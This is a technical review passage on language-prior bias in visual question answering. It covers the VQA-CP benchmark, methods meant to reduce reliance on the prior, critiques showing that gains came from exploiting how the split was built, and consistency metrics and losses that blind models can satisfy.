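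For GQA, Hudson and Manning instead sorted questions into groups, such as those about the colour of apples, and discarded questions with common answers until the distribution of answers within each group was flatter. A blind network still answered 23% of GQA's open questions correctly. Flattening the answers also doesn't guarantee that a question appears with two similar images that require different answers, so it can't replace the pair score. If one photograph shows a white car and the other a red one, a deterministic blind model gives the same answer to both and fails the pair, no matter how common white cars are in the rest of the dataset.

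Any remaining skew in VQA v2 can still raise a model's average accuracy, because the usual answers in the training set tend to be the usual answers in the test set too. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* removed that advantage by making the usual answers differ between the two sets.

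## 2017–2020: changing the usual answers between training and test

*Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* reports that balancing had lowered the share of "how many" training questions with the answer "2" only from 31% to 27%. Answers to the test questions followed much the same pattern.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, by Agrawal, Batra, Parikh and Kembhavi, introduced VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". It redistributes the questions in existing VQA datasets so that the priors, or usual answers to each type of question, differ between training and test. VQA-CP v1 comes from the first VQA dataset and VQA-CP v2 from its successor.

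### Moving whole groups of questions

The procedure starts by merging the original training and validation questions, whose answers are public.

1. Put questions with the same type (the same opening words) and the same correct answer in one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes in another group.
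2. Go through the groups in turn, adding each one to the test set unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each addition, list the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training set doesn't yet cover. Find the unassigned group that covers the most of them and add it to the training set.
4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data. All remaining groups go to the training set.

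Each group goes entirely into either training or test, so a question type and answer that occur together in training should not occur together in the test. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions changes from "tennis" in training to "skiing" in the test in VQA-CP v1, and from "tennis" to "baseball" in VQA-CP v2.

The third step also keeps the test fair by making sure that training covers most of the words and answers in the test. In VQA-CP v2, 99% of the meaningful words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. "Skiing" may never be the answer to a "what sport" question in training, but the word usually appears elsewhere in the training data. Many photographs must also appear in both sets, because the training set has about 121,000 and the test set about 98,000, which together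 exceed the 204,721 in the whole VQA collection.

The split also breaks up complementary pairs. If the answer to "Is the man standing?" is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for its partner, the two belong to different groups, so one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

### How far the scores fell

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues trained and tested six models on VQA v2, then trained them again from scratch and tested them on VQA-CP v2. The two models not yet described are Neural Module Networks, which assemble a network to fit the structure of each question, and the Stacked Attention Network (SAN), which applies attention to the image in several steps. The last three columns break down the VQA-CP v2 score, and all figures are percentages.

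| Responder | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 19.36 | 11.70 | 2.39 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 35.09 | 11.63 | 7.11 |
| Two-branch network | 51.61 | 19.73 | 34.25 | 11.39 | 14.41 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 | 38.94 | 11.92 | 25.72 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
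| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 41.01 | 11.96 | 40.57 |

The rule in the first row would score zero if annotators always agreed. The two-branch network lost the most, 32 points, and scored less than four points above the blind network. SAN and Neural Module Networks swapped ranks, so the ranking on VQA v2 had partly reflected how well models exploited the prior.

MCB stayed 20 points ahead of the question-only network. The two models must therefore give different answers to at least a fifth of the test questions, which is good evidence that the image affects many of MCB's answers. Nearly all of the lead comes from the "other" category, where MCB scores 41% and the question-only network 7%. On number questions, they are a third of a point apart. On yes/no questions, MCB scores 41%. A model that couldn't use the image would still get about half of these right by guessing, so the answer patterns MCB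 learned in training must have led it to many of its wrong answers.

The lead doesn't explain MCB's wrong answers. Some may come from the prior and others from misreading the photograph, and MCB got 40% of answers wrong even on VQA v2, where the prior helped. The 23-point fall also doesn't measure how many of its VQA v2 answers came from the prior, because when the prior and the photograph both point to "tennis", the answer is right whichever the model used.

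### Separating recognition from plausible answers

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* also proposes GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering), a model designed to make the prior harder to use. It separates recognising what is in the image from working out which answers are plausible. GVQA handles the question "What color is the dog?" as follows.

1. One component receives the image and the question without its opening words. It locates the dog and recognises concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry".
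2. Another component receives the whole question but not the image, and predicts that the answer should be a colour.
3. A third combines the two results and returns "black", the only recognised concept that is a colour.

For yes/no questions, a simple grammatical rule extracts the concept to check, such as "green" from "Is the cone green?". Another component then checks whether the image contains that concept.

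GVQA, which builds on SAN, scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with SAN's 24.96%. It also beat SAN on three other versions of the split. Accuracy rose from 38% to 58% on yes/no questions, but by less than half a point in the "other" category. The yes/no gain seems to come from the grammatical rule. On VQA-CP v1, when the researchers replaced that rule with a network that reads the question, yes/no accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, almost exactly SAN's level. On the ordinary VQA v2 questions, GVQA scored nearly four points below SAN.

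GVQA's design makes some errors easier to diagnose. Asked for the most prominent ingredient in a dish, GVQA recognised both pasta and carrots, but predicted that the answer should be a vegetable and answered "carrots". The correct answer was "pasta". An accuracy score can't distinguish this mistake from a failure to recognise the pasta.

### Training against a question-only opponent

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee change the training instead of the model. They attach a question-only network that learns to answer from the encoding, which is the main model's list of numbers for the question. The main model learns to make its own answers accurate while making the encoding as little use as possible to the question-only network. It minimises

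L_VQA − λL_Q,

where L_VQA is the main model's error, L_Q is the question-only network's error, and λ sets how much the second matters. If λ is too large, the encoding loses even the information that "What color" calls for a colour.

A second term rewards the model when the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. It uses the difference H(A|Q) − H(A|I,Q), where the first entropy comes from the question-only network and the second from the main model, which also receives the image I. A model could increase this difference just by becoming overconfident, so the researchers let the term adjust only the question encoder.

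With both terms, SAN's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96% to 33.29%, and its score on VQA v2 barely changed. UpDn, a stronger model that attends to separate objects in the image, rose only from 39.74% to 41.17% on VQA-CP v2. The gain was small because accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42% to 65% while accuracy in the "other" category fell from 46% to 35%. If the model were using the image better, its accuracy on these open questions should not have fallen so far.

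In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) found similar side effects. Training became unstable, and accuracy fell sharply on questions whose usual answers matched those in the training data. The models also tended to rely too much on visual features and miss important cues in the question.

### A score for the prior's influence

Accuracy on a shifted test measures the influence of the prior only indirectly. In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues proposed a direct measure, the language prior (LP) score. For each question type and answer, it is

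LP = (1 − P) × σ(s).

P is the fraction of the time that the model is correct when it gives that answer, and s is the answer's share of the training answers for that question type. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns s into a weight. The final score averages over the answers in each question type and then over the types. A high score should mean that the model often gives common training answers where they are wrong.

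The formula gives little weight to how common an answer is, so the score mostly measures error. Since s lies between 0 and 1, σ(s) ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73. The answer "2" makes up 27% of training answers to "how many" questions, and a wrong "2" gets a weight of 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for an answer that hardly ever occurs.

The results fit this reading. On VQA v2, with scores multiplied by 100, a question-only network gets 49.80 for "how many" and 53.55 for "what animal". The network depends entirely on the question in both cases, yet its score is lower for "how many", where the answers are more skewed. UpDn gets 48.01 and 33.81. This probably means UpDn recognises animals much better than it counts, which a table of accuracies would also show.

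Guo and colleagues also proposed a training method that compares the correct answer's score with the image to its score without the image. For UpDn on VQA v2, the best version raised accuracy from 63.20% to 63.68% and lowered the overall LP score from 29.71 to 29.44. For another model, two of the three versions made the LP score slightly worse. These changes are too small to show that the method reduced reliance on the prior, and they did not test it on VQA-CP.

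### Pointing the model at the wrong regions

Other researchers tried to make models rely on the relevant parts of the image. One method, HINT, trains the model so that the image regions people consider important most influence its answer. SCR, a related method, penalises the model if unimportant regions influence the correct answer more than important ones. Both raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to nine points.

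Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether better grounding explained these gains. They repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, which directed the models to irrelevant regions, then with random regions, and finally with random regions that changed on every pass through the training data. The choice of regions made no detectable difference to accuracy. HINT scored between 48.0% and 48.2% in the original version and all three variants, and SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2%, compared with 40.1% for UpDn alone.

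Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra training worked by making the models rely less on the prior. The models' accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. It also fell on the validation questions of VQA v2, where the prior still helps. To test the idea, the researchers added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The penalty raised UpDn's accuracy to 48.9% when applied to 1% of the training questions, with no information about which parts of the image were relevant.

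Human guidance toward relevant regions improved the models' grounding somewhat but did not make them more accurate. Shrestha and colleagues count a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region with the most influence on it is not among the three most relevant. By this measure, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were improperly grounded, but the versions trained on irrelevant or random regions did even worse.

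Grounding may still help despite these results. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to a model often lack the information needed to answer the question. Training a model to use the right region can't help much if the features for that region are wrong. When they corrected the test conditions, grounding methods were much more effective.

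### Scoring well without the image

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan also worked with Teney and others on a broader critique, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020). They argue that research on VQA-CP had become an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. They identify three common practices.

- Most methods exploit the way the split was made. Within a question type, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and the reverse.
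- VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings using the test set. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, for instance, tried a range of settings and reported the best. They note that a suitable validation set is hard even to define for yes/no questions, since its usual answers would have to differ from those of both other sets.
- To check that a method still works when the usual answers don't change, researchers retrained the model on VQA v2. That tests a different model, trained on more balanced answers.

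To show how much these practices matter, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods. One uses only the question's opening words and draws answers at random, with the training frequencies inverted so that rare answers become common. Another always replaces UpDn's top-ranked answer with its second-ranked one. They also held out 8,000 training questions to measure accuracy with unchanged priors, shown in the last column.

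| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All, shifted | All, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 | 37.62 |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| UpDn | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| UpDn, top answer discarded | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, weight 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
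| UpDn, random-image penalty, weight 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

The inverted random method receives no image, but it scores slightly higher overall than GVQA. On yes/no and number questions, it beats every published method in Teney, Kafle and colleagues' comparison. On yes/no questions, discarding UpDn's preferred answer means giving the opposite one, which nearly doubles its accuracy.

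The last two rows show a more realistic method, which pairs each training question with a random image and penalises the model for still giving the original correct answer. *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same idea and reports 57.59% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 49.50% for the best earlier method. The idea is sensible, because a model that answers "green" to "What color is the grass?" without a picture of grass must be guessing. But if nearly all the training answers to a type of yes/no question are "no", penalising "no" for random images also pushes the model towards "yes", which the shifted test rewards. A higher score could come from better use of the image or from this push.

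In Teney, Kafle and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain on the shifted test seems to come from pushing the model away from the usual answers. A penalty weight of 12 raised accuracy on that test by 17 points, mostly on yes/no and number questions, but lowered it by 10 points on the held-out questions. Retraining on VQA v2 would have hidden most of that drop, since the same penalty lowers accuracy there by less than three points. The results for the "other" category are more encouraging. When the model was trained and tested only on these questions, the best weight raised shifted accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered unchanged accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. The researchers recommend concentrating on such questions, which are much harder to answer correctly by manipulating the prior.

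### Is it wrong to guess?

Hudson and Manning object that the shifted test penalises models, "maybe unjustly", for learning real regularities in their training data. An educated guess is a reasonable strategy for both people and machines when no other information is available.

Bayes' rule shows where the objection applies. Suppose white plates outnumber black ones nine to one in training, and a dim photograph favours "black" by four to one. The combined odds are nine to four for "white", so "white" is the better answer if the test resembles the training data. If most plates in the test are black, this reasoning will often give the wrong answer, even though it is sound. But a clear photograph might favour "black" by a thousand to one, and then the prior should hardly matter. People who could see the photographs scored 83% on the first VQA dataset, so most of its photographs are probably clear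 enough. Reasonable guessing about unclear photographs can explain some of the drops in accuracy on VQA-CP, but it is unlikely to explain MCB's drop from 78% to 41% on yes/no questions.

A stronger version of the objection is that, because VQA-CP moves whole groups, nearly all the training examples for a type of yes/no question may have the answer "no". Those examples give a model no reason to use the image, so it can learn to do so only from other types of question. Low scores on these yes/no questions may reflect the training set more than the model's ability to use an image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* accepts that priors are useful, and suggests that future models could fall back on them when they are uncertain about what the image shows.

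*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) describes a later benchmark, GQA-OOD, which groups GQA questions by context and scores common and rare answers separately. For example, "red" is a common answer for roses and a rare one for violets. A model that guesses sensibly still gets credit for the common answers, but the separate score shows its failures on the rare ones. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the bias-reduction methods that the benchmark's creators tested improved accuracy on rare answers. This supports the suspicion that gains on VQA-CP were often specific to the way its answers shift between training and test.

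### What a VQA-CP score can establish

On complementary pairs with different answers, a deterministic blind model can't score above 50%. VQA-CP sets no such limit, because its test answers are still predictable from the question, even though they differ from the ones in training. If the bananas are yellow in training and green in the test, a model that answers "green" to every question about a banana's colour will be right every time. Its answers to related questions can still agree with each other. VQA-CP therefore penalises repeating the usual training answers, which is only one way of ignoring the image.

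A large drop in accuracy when the usual answers change between training and test is good evidence that a model relied on those answers, though some of the drop may come from reasonable guesses. A rise in accuracy on yes/no questions after special training is weak evidence of anything, because a random method reaches 83%.

High accuracy on open questions is more convincing evidence that a model uses the image. A question-only network scores 7% in the "other" category of VQA-CP v2, and only 27% in the same category of VQA v2, where the training prior helps. MCB scores 41% in this category of VQA-CP v2 and UpDn about 44%, and it is hard to see how they could do so without using the images. These scores are averages, however, and a model that uses the image for most open questions may still guess the colour of a banana from the question alone.

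VQA-CP also tests only one kind of change. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, notes that VQA-CP doesn't cover unfamiliar visual concepts or new combinations of familiar ones. It recommends using VQA-CP as a diagnostic alongside broader benchmarks. Teney, Kafle and colleagues suggest adding questions with altered images or wording to check that a model's answer changes when it should.

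## 2019–2023: measuring whether answers to related questions agree

Starting in 2019, several research groups scored how well a model's answer to a question about a photograph agreed with its answers to rewordings of that question or to questions whose answers followed from the first answer. Hudson and Manning expected guessing to inflate such a score less than it inflates accuracy.

### How the scores work

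Hudson and Manning generated GQA's questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. Because a program builds each question, the researchers can compute which answers to other questions follow from its answer. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is "yes", the answer to "Is the plate to the right of the apple?" must also be "yes".

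Let Q be the set of questions a model answers correctly, and let E_q be the questions entailed by question q and its correct answer. GQA's consistency score is the model's accuracy on the entailed questions, averaged over Q:

consistency = (1/|Q|) Σ (number of correct answers in E_q) / |E_q|, summing over q in Q.

If a model correctly answers "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" and gets one of two entailed questions right, the colour question contributes 1/2 to the average. If the model gets the colour wrong, the average excludes the question. A wrong answer to an entailed question always contradicts the correct answer that entails it, so 100% minus the score is a rate of contradiction.

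The consensus score measures agreement across rewordings. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, asked people to reword 40,504 questions from VQA v2 three times each, and called the result VQA-Rephrasings. If a model answers m of a question's n wordings correctly, its consensus score is the share of groups of k wordings that contain no wrong answer:

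CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right on three of four wordings scores 3/4 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2, 1/4 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4.

Ray and colleagues built ConVQA from sets of questions about a single visual fact. A program generated some sets using simple logic, and people wrote others that need common sense, such as "Is it a vegetarian pizza?" and "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?". Perfect consistency is the share of sets in which every answer is right, and average consistency is the mean accuracy within a set. A model that gets three of four questions right in every set scores 0% on perfect consistency and 75% on average consistency. Average consistency hardly measures agreement. On the sets written by people, the model Ray and colleagues tested had an average consistency of 59.61%, close to its ordinary accuracy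 of 60.03%.

Two later scores treat wrong answers differently. Tascon-Morales and colleagues report the share of known implications that a model doesn't violate. A model violates an implication when it answers the first question correctly but the one that follows from it wrongly. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) uses pairs of questions or images whose correct answers should be either the same or different. Its self-consistency score is the share of pairs on which the model's two answers match or differ as expected.

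The table shows which scores need an answer key. Its last column gives the result for a blind responder that calls a green banana "yellow" and answers every related question to match. This responder violates no implications, because a violation counts only if the first answer is correct.

| Score | Needs an answer key? | Blind responder, green banana |
|---|---|---|
| GQA consistency | Yes | The colour question drops out |
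| Consensus score | Yes | 0 |
| ConVQA, perfect or average | Yes | 0 |
| Share of implications not violated | Yes, to identify violations | 1 |
| CARETS self-consistency | No, only the expected relation | 1 |

### The GQA results

Hudson and Manning tested two rules that return the most common answer for each group of questions. One rule groups questions by answer type (such as colours), and the other by both answer type and subject (such as the colours of apples). They also tested a network that receives only the image, an LSTM that receives only the question, and three models that receive both. One of the three, MAC, is an attention model designed for questions that take several steps of reasoning. Validity is the share of answers of the right kind, such as a colour for a colour question. Plausibility is the share of answers that occur with the question's subject at least once in the dataset,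 so "red" is plausible for an apple but "purple" is not. All figures are percentages.

| Responder | Accuracy | Consistency | Validity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer by answer type | 28.93 | 51.78 | 89.02 | 75.34 |
| Most common answer by subject | 31.31 | 54.34 | 84.44 | 84.42 |
| Image only | 17.82 | 62.40 | 35.78 | 34.84 |
| Question-only LSTM | 41.07 | 68.68 | 96.39 | 87.30 |
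| LSTM with the image | 46.55 | 74.57 | 96.02 | 84.25 |
| UpDn | 49.74 | 78.71 | 96.18 | 84.57 |
| MAC | 54.06 | 81.59 | 96.16 | 84.48 |
| People | 89.3 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 97.2 |

The blind LSTM beats every model that uses the image on both validity and plausibility. Its lead on validity is too small to matter, but its three-point lead on plausibility makes sense because guessing from the language prior produces common answers, which are plausible by definition. A model that looks at the image will sometimes misread it and give an odd answer. Hudson and Manning point out that neither score depends on the particular image.

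They make a stronger claim for consistency, calling it "more robust against educated guesses" than accuracy because it examines the connections between questions. The ranking partly supports this. The blind LSTM comes below every model that receives both the question and the image, and the two simple rules come last. The score penalises the rules because they don't coordinate their guesses across groups of questions. For example, a rule can return "red" for the colour of an apple and "no" for whether the apple is red.

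The blind LSTM, which gets no image as input, still scores 68.68% on consistency, or 84% of MAC's score. On accuracy, it gets only 76% of MAC's score. MAC leads by 13 percentage points on both measures, so consistency doesn't separate the blind model from the best one any more clearly than accuracy does.

The image-only network shows how much agreement is possible without receiving the question. It must give the same answer to every question about a photograph. That answer is probably "yes" or "no" in nearly every case, since the network gets 36% of binary questions right and under 2% of open ones. It is the least accurate responder in the table, but it is more consistent than either rule. If "yes" is right for one question, it is often right for the questions that follow from that one.

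Hudson and Manning write that models such as the LSTM contradict themselves "almost half the time", but the LSTM's score of 68.68% in their table means it contradicts itself on about 31% of entailed questions. The phrase fits the two simple rules, which have contradiction rates of 48% and 46%. The abstract also gives the blind model's accuracy as 42.1%, while the table has 41.07%.

### Scoring only the questions a model got right

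GQA's consistency score counts entailed questions only when the source answer is correct, so each model is scored on a different set of questions. The accuracies for binary and open questions imply that about 47% of the test questions are binary, and that these make up about 71% of the blind LSTM's correct answers, 62% of MAC's and 48% of people's. Hudson and Manning don't report consistency separately for the two kinds of question, so it's hard to tell which of the three this difference favours.

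The effect on blind models is more predictable. A blind model is right when the photograph is typical, and in a typical photograph the usual answers to the related questions also tend to be right. Unusual photographs, where all its answers would be wrong together, are excluded.

The invented banana photographs show how this can reverse a ranking. If only the colour question counts as a source, and it entails the two yes-or-no questions, the blind responder has a consistency of 100%, because it names the right colour on 80 of 100 photographs and is coherent on all 80. The responder that looks but makes slips names the right colour on 95 and contradicts itself on 5 of those. If each contradiction is one wrong reply out of two, its consistency is (90 + 2.5)/95, or 97%, so it ranks lower despite getting 15 more colours right. Perfect consistency, as in ConVQA, gives the more sensible ranking,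 because the responder that looks gets all three answers right on 90 photographs and the blind responder does so on 80.

The difference is between a conditional probability and a joint one:

P(both right) = P(source right) × P(entailed right | source right).

GQA reports the last factor. Multiplying it by accuracy gives roughly how often a model gets both a question and one of its entailed questions right, which is 28% for the blind LSTM, 44% for MAC and 88% for people. On this measure, the blind model scores only 64% as high as MAC. Requiring right answers protects against guessing much more than requiring agreement does.

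The consensus score for all four wordings is also a joint measure. A blind model that gives the same answer to every wording has a score equal to its accuracy at both k = 1 and k = 4. A large fall from k = 1 to k = 4 shows sensitivity to wording. For MUTAN, one of the models Shah and colleagues tested, the score fell from 56.68% to 32.76%. This sensitivity is a serious fault, but eliminating it would not require MUTAN to use the image any better.

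### Right about the banana, wrong about its colour

A model may have guessed if it answers a harder question correctly but makes mistakes about the simple facts the answer depends on. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues looked for such cases. One model correctly answered "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but said "green" when asked whether the bananas were mostly green or yellow.

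The VQA-Introspect dataset separates reasoning questions, which need background knowledge, from perception questions about what is visible. For each reasoning question in part of VQA v2, workers wrote the perception questions that someone would need to answer first, producing 238,000 sub-questions. To check that these were relevant, the researchers gave other workers the sub-questions and their answers but no image. At least two of three workers answered correctly for 89% of the reasoning questions, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions.

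The researchers tested Pythia, a leading VQA model in 2018, and two new versions of it that they trained. They trained one further on the sub-questions and the other with SQuINT, a method that also pushes the model to attend to the same parts of the image for a reasoning question and its sub-question. The figures are percentages, and the row for all sub-questions is the sum of the two outcomes in which the model answers the sub-question correctly.

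| Outcome | Pythia | Trained on sub-questions | SQuINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.05 | 53.21 | 53.90 |
| Only the reasoning question right | 19.73 | 16.62 | 16.24 |
| Only the sub-question right | 17.40 | 19.40 | 19.34 |
| Both wrong | 12.83 | 10.77 | 10.52 |
| All sub-questions right | 67.45 | 72.61 | 73.24 |
| Consistency | 71.73 | 76.20 | 76.84 |
| Consistency, balanced sub-questions | 75.67 | 74.58 | 75.76 |

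Consistency here is accuracy on the sub-questions when the reasoning answer is right. Pythia scores 71.73%, so in about 28% of these cases a correct reasoning answer came with a wrong sub-answer. This suggests guessing but doesn't prove it, because a model might judge ripeness from something other than colour, such as black spots on the skin, an example Selvaraju and colleagues give. Pythia may also have seen the colour correctly but misunderstood the sub-question.

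Most of the consistency score seems to reflect how easy the sub-questions are. Pythia gets 67% of them right overall, 72% when its reasoning answer is right and 58% when that answer is wrong. The two answers are related, but Pythia is only slightly more accurate on sub-questions when its reasoning answer is right than it is overall.

SQuINT raised consistency by 5.1 points and accuracy on all sub-questions by 5.8, but there is little sign that the model's answers became more closely connected. The share of cases where it got only the sub-question right also rose, and Selvaraju and colleagues regard those cases as clear failures of reasoning.

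They also scored consistency on a balanced set of sub-questions, to check whether models were gaining consistency by exploiting biases. On that set, SQuINT's gain shrank from 5.1 points to 0.09, and further training on the sub-questions alone lowered the score by a point. Much of the apparent improvement most likely came from learning the usual answers to sub-questions. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a consistency score can rise because a model has learned the prior better.

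### Changing the question, and blurring the background

Jimenez and colleagues made over 190,000 test pairs from GQA's scene graphs, with six kinds of change. Four should leave the answer the same:

- rewording the question;
- swapping the order of options, as in "a van or a truck";
- replacing a term with a broader or narrower one, as in "green jacket" and "green clothes";
- blurring, masking or cropping away irrelevant parts of the image.

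The other two should reverse the answer, either by negating the question or by replacing a word with its opposite.

They report self-consistency and the share of pairs with both answers right. The difference is the share of pairs on which a model's answers agree but are wrong. The table shows this difference for LXMERT, a model pre-trained on images and text together. The later figures come from a version trained with 95,000 extra questions of the same kinds, about a tenth of the training data.

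In each cell, the figure before the extra training comes first.

| Change to the question | Self-consistent, % | Both right, % | Self-consistent but wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 83.8 → 94.1 | 61.9 → 81.5 | 21.9 → 12.6 |
| Order of options | 71.0 → 92.3 | 51.0 → 78.8 | 20.0 → 13.5 |
| Broader or narrower term | 83.5 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 92.4 | 6.0 → 1.6 |
| Negation | 28.1 → 90.5 | 17.0 → 83.6 | 11.1 → 6.9 |

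Before the extra training, LXMERT gave the same answer to both wordings of a question in 84% of pairs, and about a quarter of those shared answers were wrong. A user who relied on agreement alone would have accepted these wrong answers. The errors could come from the language prior or from misreading the image the same way both times, and the scores can't be used to tell which.

The negation results show that contradictions can also have causes unrelated to the image. LXMERT usually gave the same answer to "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?", so one of the two was wrong and its accuracy was close to 50%. The extra training raised accuracy on these pairs to 88%, while accuracy on GQA's validation questions stayed at about 70.6%. Jimenez and colleagues had balanced the "yes" and "no" answers, so guessing probably can't explain the 88%. Before the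 extra training, LXMERT could apparently recognise the apples well enough but didn't understand "no".

A deterministic blind model would score 100% on the test with altered images, because the correct answer never changes. Changing the image can detect a blind model only if the change should alter the answer. The six models were self-consistent on between 78.6% and 83.8% of the test's pairs, and people on 89.0%. LXMERT scored lowest of the six, below even a basic network with no pre-training.

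### Training models to agree

Several groups then trained models for consistency. The Consistency Teacher Module of Ray and colleagues uses two extra networks. One generates an entailed question from a question and its correct answer, and the other checks whether the VQA model's reply to the new question is consistent with the original question and answer. If it is, and the VQA model's confidence is above 0.7, the model trains on its own reply as if it were correct. The checker's precision was only about 70% at the strict threshold the researchers chose, so some of these training answers were probably wrong.

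The generated questions can also be poor. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, object that one generated question, "Where is this photo?", has no direct relation to the question it follows, "Has he worn sneaker?". Their method generates implications of three fixed types. If the answer to "How many people?" is "4", the model must also answer "yes" to "Are there 4 people?", "no" to "Are there 5 people?" and "yes" to "Are there any people?".

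Shah and colleagues trained a network to reword questions and penalised the VQA model for answering the rewordings incorrectly. In *Logically Consistent Loss for Visual Question Answering*, Le Ngo, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained MAC on groups of related GQA questions, using a loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) derived from the logical relations between those questions. Tascon-Morales and colleagues added a loss that penalises violated implications.

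The table sets each gain in consistency beside the change in accuracy. The consistency measures differ, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Method | Model | Consistency, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher module (Ray and colleagues) | UpDn | 25.22 → 27.49 | 59.56 → 60.15 |
| Generated rewordings (Shah and colleagues) | UpDn | 34.47 → 42.55 | 65.05 → 65.53 |
| Generated implications (Goel and colleagues) | UpDn | 65.3 → 88.1 | 63.62 → 63.57 |
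| Logic-based loss (Le Ngo and colleagues) | MAC | 74.54 → 79.21 | 55.80 → 56.01 |
| Implication loss (Tascon-Morales and colleagues) | LXMERT | 76.24 → 78.75 | 75.10 → 75.17 |
| Implication loss, eye scans (Tascon-Morales and colleagues) | Medical model | 89.95 → 95.78 | 81.15 → 83.59 |

Consistency rose in every row, by 2 to 23 points. Accuracy changed by less than a point in every row except the eye scans. Consistency is useful in itself, since users will trust a model less if it contradicts itself. But if the gains had come from better use of the images, accuracy should usually have risen more.

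The largest gain is also the easiest to explain without the image. A program generated the implications by rule, and the correct answer is always "yes" for two of the three types and "no" for the third. If the types were equally common, always answering "yes" would score 67%, slightly more than UpDn's 65.3% before training. On implications written by people, the same training raised consistency only from 67.14% to 74.38%. UpDn had probably learned a good deal about the form of the generated questions.

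Le Ngo and colleagues give the example of a cat lying on a towel. The ordinary MAC model answered three questions about what was under the cat with "paper", "blanket" and "blanket". After consistency training, it answered "paper" all three times. They count this in the method's favour because the wrong answers are at least consistent. For someone trying to detect errors, this is worse, because the disagreement was the only sign that the answers were wrong. The retrained model also answered "yes" when asked whether there was a towel under the cat.

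### A blind model can minimise a consistency loss

The loss of Tascon-Morales and colleagues makes the underlying problem easy to see. Suppose that one question-answer pair implies another, as "the banana is yellow" implies "yes, it is yellow". Let π₁ be the probability the model gives to the first answer and π₂ the probability it gives to the second. The loss for the pair is

L = −(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂.

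The loss is large when the model affirms the first answer and denies the second. With natural logarithms, it is 9.1 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.056 when both are 0.99 or both are 0.01.

A blind model might give "yellow" a probability of 0.99 for every banana and answer the yes-or-no questions to match. For a photograph of a yellow banana, its loss on the implication above is 0.056. For a green banana, the relevant implication is from "green" to "yes, it is green". The model gives both of those answers a probability of 0.01, so the loss is again 0.056, although it answers both questions wrongly. As the model becomes more certain, the loss approaches zero on every photograph.

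The loss can't go below zero. A model that reads every image perfectly and a blind model that answers consistently both approach that minimum, for the same reason that a blind model can pass any check that varies only the question.

The loss rewards a blind model for being overconfident in its prior. If 80% of bananas are yellow, a calibrated blind model would give "yellow" and "yes, it is yellow" a probability of 0.8 each. When the two probabilities are equal, the formula gives the entropy of a yes-or-no guess, which is 0.50 here. Raising both probabilities to 0.99 cuts the loss by nearly 90% without making any answer more accurate. A model can also avoid the penalty by never giving the first answer in an implication. If it answers that every banana is purple and that none is yellow or green, it violates none of the implications that start from a banana's true colour.

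Researchers don't train on consistency alone. Tascon-Morales and colleagues minimise the ordinary VQA loss plus λ times the consistency loss, and only the ordinary loss rewards answers for matching the image. As they increased λ, consistency kept rising, while accuracy rose at first and then fell. They explain that a model can be consistent without answering correctly. Shah and colleagues added their consistency term only after the early stages of training, because the question-answering and rewording networks could otherwise "cheat" by both producing undesirable outputs.

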